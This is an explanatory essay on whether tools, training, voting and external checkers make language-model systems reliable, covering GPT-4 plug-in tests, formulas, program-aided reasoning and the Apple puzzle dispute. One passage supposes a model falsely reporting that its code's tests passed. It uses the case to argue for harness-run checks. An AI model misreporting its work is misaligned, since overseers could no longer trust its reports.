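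So GPT-4 chose a suitable tool and wrote a correct expression, and the tool did what the call specified. GPT-4 went wrong only when it read the result. It could have made a second call for a decimal, as it did on the aeroplane problem, where Wolfram Alpha had also returned an unevaluated expression. GPT-4 could evidently write such a call but did not always do so when it needed one.

With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 approached the same problem through an integral, had Python print a decimal, and correctly answered 0.00436. The researchers then accidentally ran the same problem again with the same model and tool. GPT-4 took the natural logarithm of 10 to be 1 instead of 2.3, so its answer was wrong by a factor of 2.3.

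### Aaronson's reading and a later model

Aaronson drew a more hopeful lesson from the same results. He compared GPT-4 to an enthusiastic student with grades of B or B+. He estimated that it solved difficult word problems "maybe a third of the time", which was too rarely to rely on but astounding by the standards of a few years earlier. He thought many of the failures came from a poor connection between GPT-4 and the plug-ins, and that improving this connection could bring enormous gains. He also guessed, without data, that a person who checked and corrected GPT-4 as it worked could already get excellent accuracy.

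The labels in the study support Davis on where most of the errors lay, at least in the hardest set. A better connection would have helped with the reserved letter and the unit conversion, but not with the water in the cylinder. Repeating a problem also fixes only some errors. On the study's project page, Davis and Aaronson list another test from 2023, in which GPT-4 with Code Interpreter tried 13 first-year university problems ten times each. The most common answer was right for all 13. Taking the most common answer removes slips that vary from run to run, such as the logarithm error, but not a misreading that the model makes nearly every time.

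In September 2024, Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a long chain of thought before it answers. It scored 24 out of 32, 48 out of 53 and 18 out of 20 (Davis, 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*). These counts are slightly imprecise, because he says five Calculation-Free answers were wrong but lists six, and he counted two answers with small errors as right. The problems and answers had also been online for a year, so o1-preview might have seen them in training, though Davis doubted that this mattered much. Still, the improvement on the hardest set, from 10 to 24, is too large for imprecise counting to explain.

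Davis describes no tool calls by o1-preview, and a tool would have prevented some of its remaining errors. Asked how many total lunar eclipses occurred between Jules Verne's death and the first Moon landing, it gave a list of dates that it attributed to NASA but that bore no relation to NASA's list. In another answer it dropped a factor of π². Most of the other errors involved spatial reasoning. For example, o1-preview gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side of the Moon as for one on the near side, although the Moon would block the far-side astronaut's view of the Earth. On the city questions, it looked up latitudes and longitudes and applied a standard formula for area. It got all three that Davis tried right, and he assumed that it would get the other nine right by the same method.

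These results fit Marcus and Davis's view that the model was the weak part, since a better model raised the scores far more than either plug-in's accuracy could have. They also show that the weakness was not permanent, because much of the gap in turning words into mathematics closed in just over a year, in a system that was still a language model.

### The argument as a formula

Marcus and Davis's case rests on three premises:

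1. To answer correctly with a tool, a model has to call it, choose the right one, write the right arguments and read the result correctly.
2. The model sometimes fails at each of these.
3. The tool receives only the arguments, not the question behind them, so it cannot correct a call that is valid but wrong.

It follows that the system will sometimes be wrong even if the tool never is, and that a more accurate tool cannot change this. A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

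P = c·s·a·t·r + (1 − c)·m

P is the probability of a correct answer. The first term covers questions for which the model calls a tool, and the second covers those it answers from memory. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Probability that | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | the model calls a tool | 0.95 |
| s | it chooses the right tool | 0.97 |
| a | it writes the right arguments | 0.95 |
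| t | the tool returns a correct result | 1 |
| r | the model reads the result correctly | 0.98 |
| m | the model is right from memory when it makes no call | 0.6 |

The first term is 0.858 and the second is 0.030, so P is about 0.89. Even with a perfect tool, the system gets 11 questions in 100 wrong, although the model does each of its four jobs correctly at least 95% of the time. A tool that failed once in a hundred calls would lower P by less than one percentage point, while perfect arguments would raise it by about 4.5 points, to 0.93. Misreading the question counts as a failure under a, because it leads to the wrong expression, and on problems like Davis's a would be far below 0.95.

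The simple product is exact only if each value is the chance of success given that the earlier steps went right. Researchers often measure the steps separately, and multiplying those averages assumes that failures at different steps are independent. But a confusing question may cause trouble at every step. If the failures at the steps measured by s, a and r all fell on the same questions, all three steps would succeed 95% of the time, compared with 90% if the failures were independent.

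The formula also allows only one attempt. If the model noticed and repaired half of its failed calls, P would rise to about 0.93. Long tasks need many calls, so errors can build up or the model can correct them.

Finally, m covers only the questions the model answers without a call. It will be close to 1 if the model skips the calculator only when it can answer correctly without it, but may be far below the model's usual accuracy if the model skips the calculator when it is confident and wrong.

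### How much a ceiling matters

The argument is right that, with a perfect tool, the formula gives a ceiling that depends entirely on the model. But the tool can still be useful, because the fair comparison is with the same model working alone. If the model in the example would answer 60% of all the questions correctly from memory, the tool cuts its wrong answers from 40 in 100 to 11.

Davis and Aaronson did not measure GPT-4's unaided score. They were confident that the plug-ins made it much stronger, but acknowledged running few tests without them. In their transcripts, GPT-4 alone used the right formulas on three problems but got the arithmetic wrong. When asked for the error in Stirling's approximation to 10!, it answered 3,151,918.53, but the correct answer is about 30,104. With either plug-in, it got all three problems right. The researchers chose these excerpts unsystematically, so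 they do not show how often this happened, but in these cases the tools completely removed the arithmetic errors.

A tool can also make a model less accurate. Calling it helps only when s·a·t·r is greater than the model's chance of being right from memory. In the example, a call leads to a correct answer about 90% of the time, so a model that was right on 95% of questions without the tool would fall to about 91% if it called the tool as often as in the example. Similarly, the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' small model on school maths fell as its tool use rose.

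The upper limit given by the formula depends on how reliably the model does its four jobs. If it did each correctly 99% of the time, P would be about 0.97. A student checking homework could accept three errors in a hundred, but a hospital calculating doses could not.

### Judging when to call and what to believe

A harder version of the argument is that some of the model's tasks need the very competence the tool was meant to supply. Copying two numbers into a calculator takes little skill, but the model must recognise that its own answer may be wrong to decide that a sum needs a calculator, and it must have some idea of the right answer to decide whether to believe the result. When GPT-4 treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26, nothing in its reply showed that it needed help with the comparison. Adding a second tool to check the first would not solve this problem, because the model would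 still have to decide when to use the second tool and whether to believe its result.

GPT-4 could sometimes tell that a result was wrong without being able to say why. One problem required the speed of a molecule with as much energy as a moving piece of zinc. GPT-4 used a formula that ignores relativity and found that the molecule would travel faster than light. It correctly called this impossible, but suggested that the mistake might be in the question. On another problem, it calculated that a straight tunnel from New York to Tel Aviv would be slightly longer than the route over the Earth's surface. It called this surprising, but attributed it to the Earth not being a perfect sphere. Davis and Aaronson concluded that GPT-4 had some ability to detect nonsensical results, but little ability to diagnose the cause or recover.

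However, checking an answer is often easier than producing it, which limits the scope of the harder argument. People who can't multiply five-digit numbers in their heads usually know that they can't, and can still tell when a product has too many digits. In the prime-number problem, GPT-4 had already written that the density of primes near n is about 1 / ln n. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁰⁰ is about 230, so one more short step would have shown that 10⁻²² was absurd. GPT-4 had the knowledge it needed but failed to apply it, and training might reduce failures of that sort. In the water problem, by contrast, seeing that 2.72 cm is wrong takes the same understanding of the situation as solving the problem. The harder argument is therefore strongest where the main difficulty is turning a situation into mathematics, and weakest for plain arithmetic.

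The argument also assumes that the model makes all these judgements. A developer can instead write ordinary code that always calls the calculator for certain questions, or have a separate program accept or reject the model's output. Marcus himself has come to stress this option. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because part of it is conventional if-then rules with 486 branch points. He thinks Anthropic wrote those rules because a language model alone was too erratic for the job. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he described hybrid systems as a stronger starting point, but not yet a full answer.

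## The case that tools and training remove most of the errors

Supporters of tool use can accept that a model's own mistakes limit how reliable the whole system can be, but they argue that this limit is high and rising. A model with a tool still has to set up a calculation and read the result, but it no longer has to carry the calculation out. Calling the tool creates a few new chances of error, but these hardly depend on the length of the calculation, whereas the chance of a slip without the tool grows with every step. Training can then make the model better at the work it still does.

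### Wolfram's foundation tool

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist whose company makes Wolfram Alpha, was an early advocate of this view. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he proposed connecting it to Wolfram Alpha. His company released its plug-in two months later, and Davis and Aaronson went on to test it.

In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, Wolfram (2026) again argued that language models are broad and in many ways human-like, but are not precise and do not do deep computation. He wants one general "foundation tool" to supply both the computation and exact knowledge. In what he calls computation-augmented generation, software adds material to the model's text, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but computes that material on the spot instead of finding it in a document. He recalled that in 2023 it was an open question whether models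 might learn to do deep computation themselves and not need tools. He now expects most of the growth in models' practical value to come from how people connect them to other systems.

Wolfram sells the tool he recommends, and his essay launched three products without reporting any accuracy tests to support his position. His colleague Jon McLoone had been more candid about the plug-in in a 2023 interview with AI News, *Wolfram Research*. He said that when the model controlled the tool calls, it often skipped them and made something up unless the prompt firmly told it to use the tool. He had never seen it ignore facts that software had computed first and put into the prompt. This is one employee's impression, but he had no commercial reason to exaggerate the plug-in's failures.

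### Writing a program instead of doing the sums

In program-aided reasoning, which dates from late 2022, the model writes a short program, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output. A program can repeat steps and store intermediate values, so one call to the interpreter can replace hundreds of calls to a calculator.

Suppose two bank accounts each start with $1,000. One pays 10% interest a year. The other pays 5%, and its owner adds $500 at the end of each year. After how many years does the first account hold more? GPT-4 got a similar problem wrong in Davis and Aaronson's study when it worked through the balances in its reply. It could have written this instead:

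```python
a, b, years = 1000, 1000, 0
while a <= b:
    a = a * 1.10
    b = b * 1.05 + 500
    years = years + 1
print(years)
```

The interpreter prints 50. Working this out by hand takes 50 rounds of two multiplications, an addition and a comparison, or 200 operations. A model that got each operation right 99.9% of the time, and never caught a mistake, would reach the correct answer 82% of the time. With 2,000 operations, its chance of a correct answer would fall to 14%, but the program would still be six lines long.

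The model still has to understand the question. If it added the $500 before the interest instead of after, the program would run without an error and print the wrong answer, 51.

The interpreter might not account for all of this method's success, because writing code could itself help a model reason more carefully. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by comparing three ways of working. It tested six models on 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks.

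| How the model worked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| It reasoned in words | 17.21% |
| It wrote a program and worked out the output itself | 17.37% |
| It wrote the same program and Python ran it | 48.84% |

Writing code made almost no difference unless Python ran it. In 33.08% of cases, Python gave the right answer where the model had made a mistake following its own program. The reverse happened in only 1.61%. This is direct evidence that models are better at writing a calculation down than at carrying it out.

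The models were small or older, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so stronger models would probably score higher on all three. But even with an interpreter that ran every program exactly as written, just over half of the answers were wrong. Most of those errors must have been in the programs, where Marcus and Davis would expect them. The models had only one attempt, so they could not read an error message and fix the code.

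### Looking facts up instead of storing them

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved a similar advantage for knowledge. They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". A dataset gives one value for every pairing of a name with an attribute. Their first theorem covers a type of model that has to answer from memory. If, for every possible dataset, some setting of its weights gives all the right answers, then

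P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ

P is the number of parameters (individual weights), b is the number of bits that store each one, N is the number of names, and Vₐ is the number of possible values for attribute a. The sum runs over all attributes.

The proof is a counting argument. P parameters of b bits each allow at most 2^(bP) settings. If the attributes have V₁, V₂, … possible values, there are (V₁ × V₂ × …)^N possible datasets. Each dataset needs its own setting, because one setting cannot give two different answers to the same question. So there must be at least as many settings as datasets, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

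In the experiments, each invented person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which comes to about 31 bits per person. Earlier research suggests that language models store roughly 2 bits per parameter in practice, so a model would need about 16 million parameters to memorise a million such people. This estimate assumes that the facts are unrelated. When members of the same family had matching details, smaller models could memorise the data.

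The second theorem gives the model a database to query. Houliston and colleagues show that a single transformer, the standard design for language models, can then answer every question about any dataset of this kind. It needs at most eight layers, and its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. They prove this by constructing the model, which has to do four things:

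1. recognise which attribute the question asks about
2. write the fixed words of the query for that attribute
3. copy the name from the question into the query
4. copy the value that the database returns into the answer.

None of these steps requires the model to know the fact, so adding more people to the database does not require a larger model.

The theorem assumes that questions follow fixed templates and that the database is correct. It proves that some set of weights lets the model make every call perfectly, but not that training will produce them. In the paper's opening illustration, the database returns a birth year of 1998 and the model answers 1988, which is presumably a slip in the illustration but is the kind of error the theorem rules out.

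The experiments partly fill this gap. The researchers trained tiny models from scratch and looked for the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. The size needed kept growing with the number of facts for models without a database, but levelled off at about 1,000 facts for models with one. With fewer facts than that, models with a database still memorised the answers and did badly on new databases. They learned to look things up only when there were too many facts to memorise easily.

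The team also trained existing models with up to 8 billion parameters. Once the dataset was large enough, these models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps. They kept almost all of their general language ability, measured by a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a text. Memorising the facts instead took far more training and lowered the models' scores on that test, especially for the smaller models.

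### Solutions that are too long to write out

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves two results about computation. The first is that, for certain problems, the set of responses a model produces with at least some probability ε is larger when the model has a tool. A response here includes any tool calls and their results.

The proof uses a function that turns each input into m random bits. A model with a tool can call the function, but a model without one has to guess the bits and is right with probability 1 / 2^m. If m is 20 and a model with the tool produces a certain correct response half the time, the same model without the tool produces it about once in two million tries. Any ε between those two probabilities separates the two models.

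This problem is artificial because the answer depends on information that only the tool has. The proof also shows that a model with a tool can still give every response it could give without one, but not that it will give each one as often. This matters because Luo and colleagues' small model became less accurate on school maths when it learned to call tools more.

The second theorem is closer to ordinary use. It sets a budget of B tokens for the prompt, the model's text, and everything that passes to and from the tool. A method of solving a problem counts as feasible if the model has any chance of writing a response that uses it and fits the budget. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, but writing out the checks takes millions. So for any budget, some problems are too large to solve in text but small enough to solve with a program.

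A model that writes the right program once in a million tries satisfies this definition, so the theorem shows what tools make possible but not how often models succeed. The theorem also assumes that the program stays short as the problem grows. One of Lin and Xu's examples solves 1,000 equations in one line of code, but the equations have a million coefficients. If these are not already in a file, the model has to write them out, which also uses up the budget.

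Some tools add no computing power, even in principle. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that read text in order and keep a fixed amount of memory. They proved that such a model, given some extra memory, can itself do the work of a tool whose own memory is finite and whose messages come from a fixed set. Replacing a tool that has 1,024 possible internal states takes only ten extra bits, plus a constant. But the model would still have to learn to do the tool's work without mistakes, so the tool may be much more reliable in practice.

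Lin and Xu tested their argument on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, using 512 of the hardest problems from an olympiad-level mathematics set. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts was right. The model solved 15.4% of the problems only with a Python interpreter and 1.8% only without it. The interpreter helped even on the problems that depended least on computation, where it raised the score by about 9%. In this comparison, they describe reinforcement learning only for the model with the interpreter, so some of the gain may come from that training.

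### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, started a public argument about how much of this work a model should be able to do alone. The study tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four kinds of puzzle without tools. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

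Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and with enough disks they failed every time. As the puzzles approached that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers saw this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

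Lawsen (2025) blamed the test instead in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, and the study had marked models as wrong for not finding one. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits. With 15 disks, the solution takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, while Lawsen put the limits at 64,000 or 100,000.

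Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also noted that the models usually failed long before reaching the length limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Models also tended to fail River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. These are strong replies to the claim that length limits caused the collapse, but they do not weaken the case for tools, which assumes that models are bad at carrying out long procedures. The models did no better when they were given the method, which supports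 that assumption.

The two sides disagree about what the test should measure. Shojaee and colleagues left tools out because they wanted to test reasoning, and compared this to a teacher who makes students integrate by hand. They also asked how a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Lawsen's result suggests that it sometimes can, because some of the same models wrote a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi even though they could not carry out the steps themselves. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and the models had probably seen its solution in training, so the result is weaker evidence that they could write a program for an unfamiliar problem.

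Other critics focused on the models' lack of tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, called the collapse an "agentic gap" rather than a limit on reasoning. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for Apple's puzzles. They reported that reasoning models with tools outperformed models without extended reasoning at various levels of difficulty.

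Marcus sided with Apple and said he was not interested in an artificial general intelligence "that can't do arithmetic". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, answered that he cares only whether models are useful now, and finds reasoning models even more interesting with tools. Willison's standard is more relevant to someone who depends on the answer, because it applies to the whole system, though Marcus's matters more for predicting whether a model will notice when its program is wrong.

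*The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, adds more recent evidence for the premise. It reports that leading models become less accurate on exact multi-step tasks as their written reasoning gets longer, with a threshold at roughly 19 to 31 steps. Its title includes a recommendation to hand such tasks to a tool beyond that point.

### How much training can improve the calls

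If most of the remaining errors are in the model's calls, the optimistic case depends on whether training can reduce them. On narrow tasks, training can almost eliminate them. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) reports that older models learned to call arithmetic tools almost perfectly when training kept repeating earlier examples. On GLUE, a set of language tasks, every call was correct, so all the remaining errors came from the tool. Davis and Aaronson found the opposite in GPT-4, but interpreting their word problems is much harder than turning a fixed type of question into a call.

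Tools can also help a model handle larger problems than those it trained on. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models with a fixed-size memory to trace calculations through a network of variables, using a tool that searched the problem's text. The models could then solve networks with 1,000 nodes, larger than any they had trained on.

On harder problems, the benefits are large but less complete. Reinforcement learning with an interpreter raised the score of Feng and colleagues' model on competition mathematics from 26.7% to 67.0%. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that when better models use code, they more often check intermediate results, abandon attempts that fail, and work backwards from the goal. Adding examples of this behaviour to the training improved two of three small models, but the third performed worse than with standard training.

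Calling a tool more often does not guarantee more correct answers. On one difficult problem, Lin and Xu's model wrote no code in 4 of 16 attempts. They changed the training to favour correct answers that used code early, and the model then used code in all 16, with the median number of calls rising from 2 to 13. Across the whole competition, however, average accuracy stayed about the same. Training had largely corrected the model's underuse of the tool, but that underuse had not been limiting its score.

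Wu and colleagues' squaring problems require almost no interpretation, so they test little besides arithmetic. GPT-OSS-120B solved all of them with a calculator, compared with 11% without one under a tight length limit.

Progress has also been fast on problems that need much more interpretation. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) reviewed forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Todd was more optimistic than most and had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, has let models run Python code in its own tests, so the rise is good evidence of how far systems have come, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from code and how much from better mathematical reasoning.

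### Average accuracy and repeated success

Critics can object that a high average is not the same as reliability. Most of the results above do not measure repeated success directly.

| Result | What the score counts | Does it measure repeated success? |
|---|---|---|
| Houliston and colleagues, 95% recall | Share of facts recalled | No |
| Tong and colleagues, 48.84% | Average over problems, models and three runs | No |
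| Lin and Xu, 512 hard problems | At least one success in 256 attempts | No |
| Shojaee and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | Share of 25 attempts at the same puzzle | Yes, but without tools |
| FrontierMath, 94% | Share of problems solved | No |

Lin and Xu's measure is the least informative about reliability because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With 256 attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as solved. A model like this is useful if a checker can pick out the right answer, but of little use to someone who asks once. Shojaee and colleagues' scores do show repeated success, because every attempt at the Tower of Hanoi with a given number of disks is an attempt at the same puzzle.

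Still, a high average limits how unreliable a system can be. Suppose a system succeeds in 94% of single attempts on average, and repeated attempts at a problem are independent. If it always solves 94% of the problems and never solves the rest, it will get 94% of them right five times in a row. If it instead has a 94% chance of solving each problem, it will get about 73% of them right five times in a row. Any other distribution of successes gives a result between the two. For Tong and colleagues' average of 48.84%, the range is 3% to 49%, so repeated success is hard to predict from that average.

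This objection weakens as the average rises. At 99.9%, a model would answer at least 99.5% of the problems correctly five times in a row. But this holds only for questions like those in the test, and it covers only the final answers. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka) found that models with a code interpreter can give answers that look correct but lack a coherent justification.

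## The case for putting the reliable part outside the model

Marcus and Davis's argument and the replies to it are about tools that the model consults. Other researchers expect models to keep making mistakes, and want a reliable program to limit the effects of those mistakes instead.

Suppose a model is writing code that has a suite of tests. If the test suite is a tool the model can call, the model may fail to run it, or may wrongly report that the tests passed. If the harness instead runs the same tests on everything the model writes and discards whatever fails, neither mistake can let failing code reach the user.

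### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The problem is older than language models. In January 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave five lectures on building an accurate computer from parts that sometimes fail, which at the time meant vacuum tubes. The basic method in von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), which appeared in print in 1956, is to send the same input to three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

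3η² − 2η³

Three machines form three pairs, and both machines in a given pair are wrong with probability η². Adding up the pairs counts a failure of all three machines three times, so the formula subtracts 2η³. When η is 0.1, the result is 0.028. A majority vote of three independent tries, each right 90% of the time, is therefore right 97.2% of the time. With five tries, it is right 99.1% of the time.

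Whatever counts the votes can also fail. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the error becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A vote counter that fails once in a hundred times would raise the error in the example from 2.8% to 3.7%.

Von Neumann then considered a long computation with a vote after every stage, so that the error from one stage becomes the η of the next. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles a little above ε (at about 10% when ε is 8%). If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards 50%, and the output is no better than a coin toss. To prove that the method works for any circuit, he needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time.

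His first method triples the size of the machine with every stage, so a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts. His second method, which carries each signal on a large bundle of wires, needed fewer parts. Even so, a machine with 2,500 tubes would have needed about 14,000 wires in place of each single wire to run for eight hours between errors. Asking a language model the same question three times takes very little extra computation by comparison.

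Von Neumann also pointed out that no system can be more reliable than its last part, which produces the output. In ordinary tool use that part is the model, but if a vote or a checker comes after the model, the last part is conventional software.

Voting, too, improves accuracy only when each try is right often enough. If there are only two possible answers and each try is right 40% of the time, a vote of three is right only 35% of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows mathematically that adding voters moves accuracy towards 100% when each is right more than half the time and towards zero when each is right less than half the time. With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the other votes are spread across different wrong answers.

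### When the copies make the same mistakes

All of this assumes that the tries fail independently. Suppose half the errors in the 90% example have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous question that misleads every copy. A vote of three is then right 94.2% of the time instead of 97.2%, and adding more votes can't raise it above 95%. Von Neumann called his assumption about errors unrealistic, and his design shuffled the wires in each bundle to stop their errors from becoming linked.

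Decades ago, software engineers tried to build reliable systems from unreliable programs using N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. In a well-known experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs by different people often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read an unclear specification in the same way. Language models make extra versions easy to produce, so the question of whether voting makes a system reliable has come up again.

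Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, then compared the gain from voting with what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of that gain, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%.

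Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, it would have reached roughly 0.95. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. When the researchers read the faulty code, they found that failures that looked different often came from the same underlying fault. Some of the shared failures may only reflect test cases that are too hard for most programs, but the vote still gets those cases wrong.

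A vote can also be worse than its best member. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three small or older models read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard statements. For chemicals with at least two statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 70. A majority vote of the three made one error in 70. Voting protected the system against the weakest model, but a developer who already knew which model was best would have gained nothing by adding the vote. The test covered only nine substances, too few to show with any confidence that the vote and the best model differ in accuracy. The researchers also calculated that a voting program that failed 5% of the time would largely erase the vote's advantage over the second-best model.

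### A million steps with a vote at each one

Voting has worked best on steps so small that the model seldom gets one wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In Apple's study, the reasoning models working alone had begun to fail at seven or eight disks.

The researchers used a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The harness repeated the call until one answer had come back three more times than any other, then passed the resulting position to the next call. It discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because early tests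 had shown that such replies often came from faulty reasoning.

If each reply is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a step with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. Suppose p is 99.9%. Without voting, the model would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle, and its chance of making none would be practically zero. With a lead of three votes, a wrong answer wins about one step in a billion, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger one.

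The real run finished without an error. The failures were close enough to independent for the method to work. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. But a few positions were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes on a step were also both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding long and badly formatted replies removed some of these double errors, which helped more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

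The prompt contained the strategy and the researchers had cut the task into steps, so the model did no planning in this experiment. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle without a language model. They were testing whether a system could carry out a very long procedure with a model that makes mistakes, and it could. They leave open how many useful tasks can be divided into steps this small, each with one right answer that the harness can recognise by exact comparison.

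### Letting the model propose and a program decide

A checker can catch a mistake that most of the model's answers share, because it tests each answer against something other than the model's own output. A vote cannot catch that mistake because it only compares the answers with one another.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues proposed a general design of this kind in 2024, mainly for planning. The model suggests a plan, and outside programs check it. If they find a fault, the harness sends a description of it back to the model and prompts it for another plan. If the checkers are sound, meaning they never accept a wrong plan, every plan that leaves the system is correct, however poor the model is. A poor model only makes the system slower or leaves it without an answer.

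The design is attractive because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A program can check a Tower of Hanoi solution without being able to solve the puzzle. It plays the moves in order, confirms that no disk lands on a smaller one, and checks the final position.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites Kambhampati's work and applies the same division to engineering. It traces the division to the Simplex architecture, which aerospace engineers have adapted for flight control. There, a fast but unproven controller flies the aircraft, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the aircraft nears the edge of a safe range. In GURU, learned models propose actions, a rules program checks each important action against fixed limits before it runs, and a trusted physics simulation makes the final decision. The researchers think an ordinary harness makes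 a model's proposals more useful but doesn't change which component is allowed to make the final decision.

One paper concludes that language models should not automate important safety decisions, but its results do not test that claim directly. For example, the share of aircraft simulations that ran successfully rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 attempts, but the workflow had many parts besides the checks. Employees of the company that built the system wrote the paper.

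*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) defines outside checking more exactly. It requires that the verdict come from a component other than the one that produced the output, and that the harness enforce it. This excludes a model that criticises its own draft and a checker that the model can overrule. In a pilot with only five questions, each requiring four linked searches, an 8-billion-parameter model without checks answered in none of ten runs, and every run ended at a limit on steps or tokens. With checks, it answered in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. Most of the corrections came from simple rules in ordinary code. The checked version also had better control of when to repeat or stop an action, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement.

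### What a checker does to the error rate

Few checkers are perfectly sound, but an imperfect one can still help a great deal. Suppose 60% of a model's proposals are correct, and a checker rejects 5% of the correct ones and accepts 0.1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the checker accepts 5,700 of the 6,000 correct ones and 4 of the 4,000 wrong ones. So 4 of the 5,704 accepted proposals are wrong, or about 0.07%.

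Aksu puts the same result in terms of odds:

odds after checking = odds before checking × (share of good proposals accepted / share of bad proposals accepted)

Here the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The checker multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.001, or 950, which gives 1,425 accepted right answers for every accepted wrong one. If a checker accepts good and bad proposals equally often, the multiplier is 1 and checking does not improve the odds.

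The checker accepts 57.04% of proposals, so one try often leaves the user with no answer. The harness can run the model up to five times. If the tries are independent, the chance that the checker rejects all five is 0.4296⁵, or about 1.5%, so the system gives an answer about 98.5% of the time. A majority vote over the same five tries would be right only 68% of the time if the wrong answers all agreed.

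The next table varies the quality of the model and the checker. The checker always rejects 5% of good proposals.

| Proposals that are correct | Bad proposals that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are wrong | Questions answered within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.07% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.7% | 98.6% |
| 60% | 10% | 6.6% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 39.6% |

A system with a lax checker looks slightly better if you count only how often it answers. In the last row, the model is wrong nine times in ten, but more than 99% of the accepted answers are right. The model's errors mostly result in unanswered questions.

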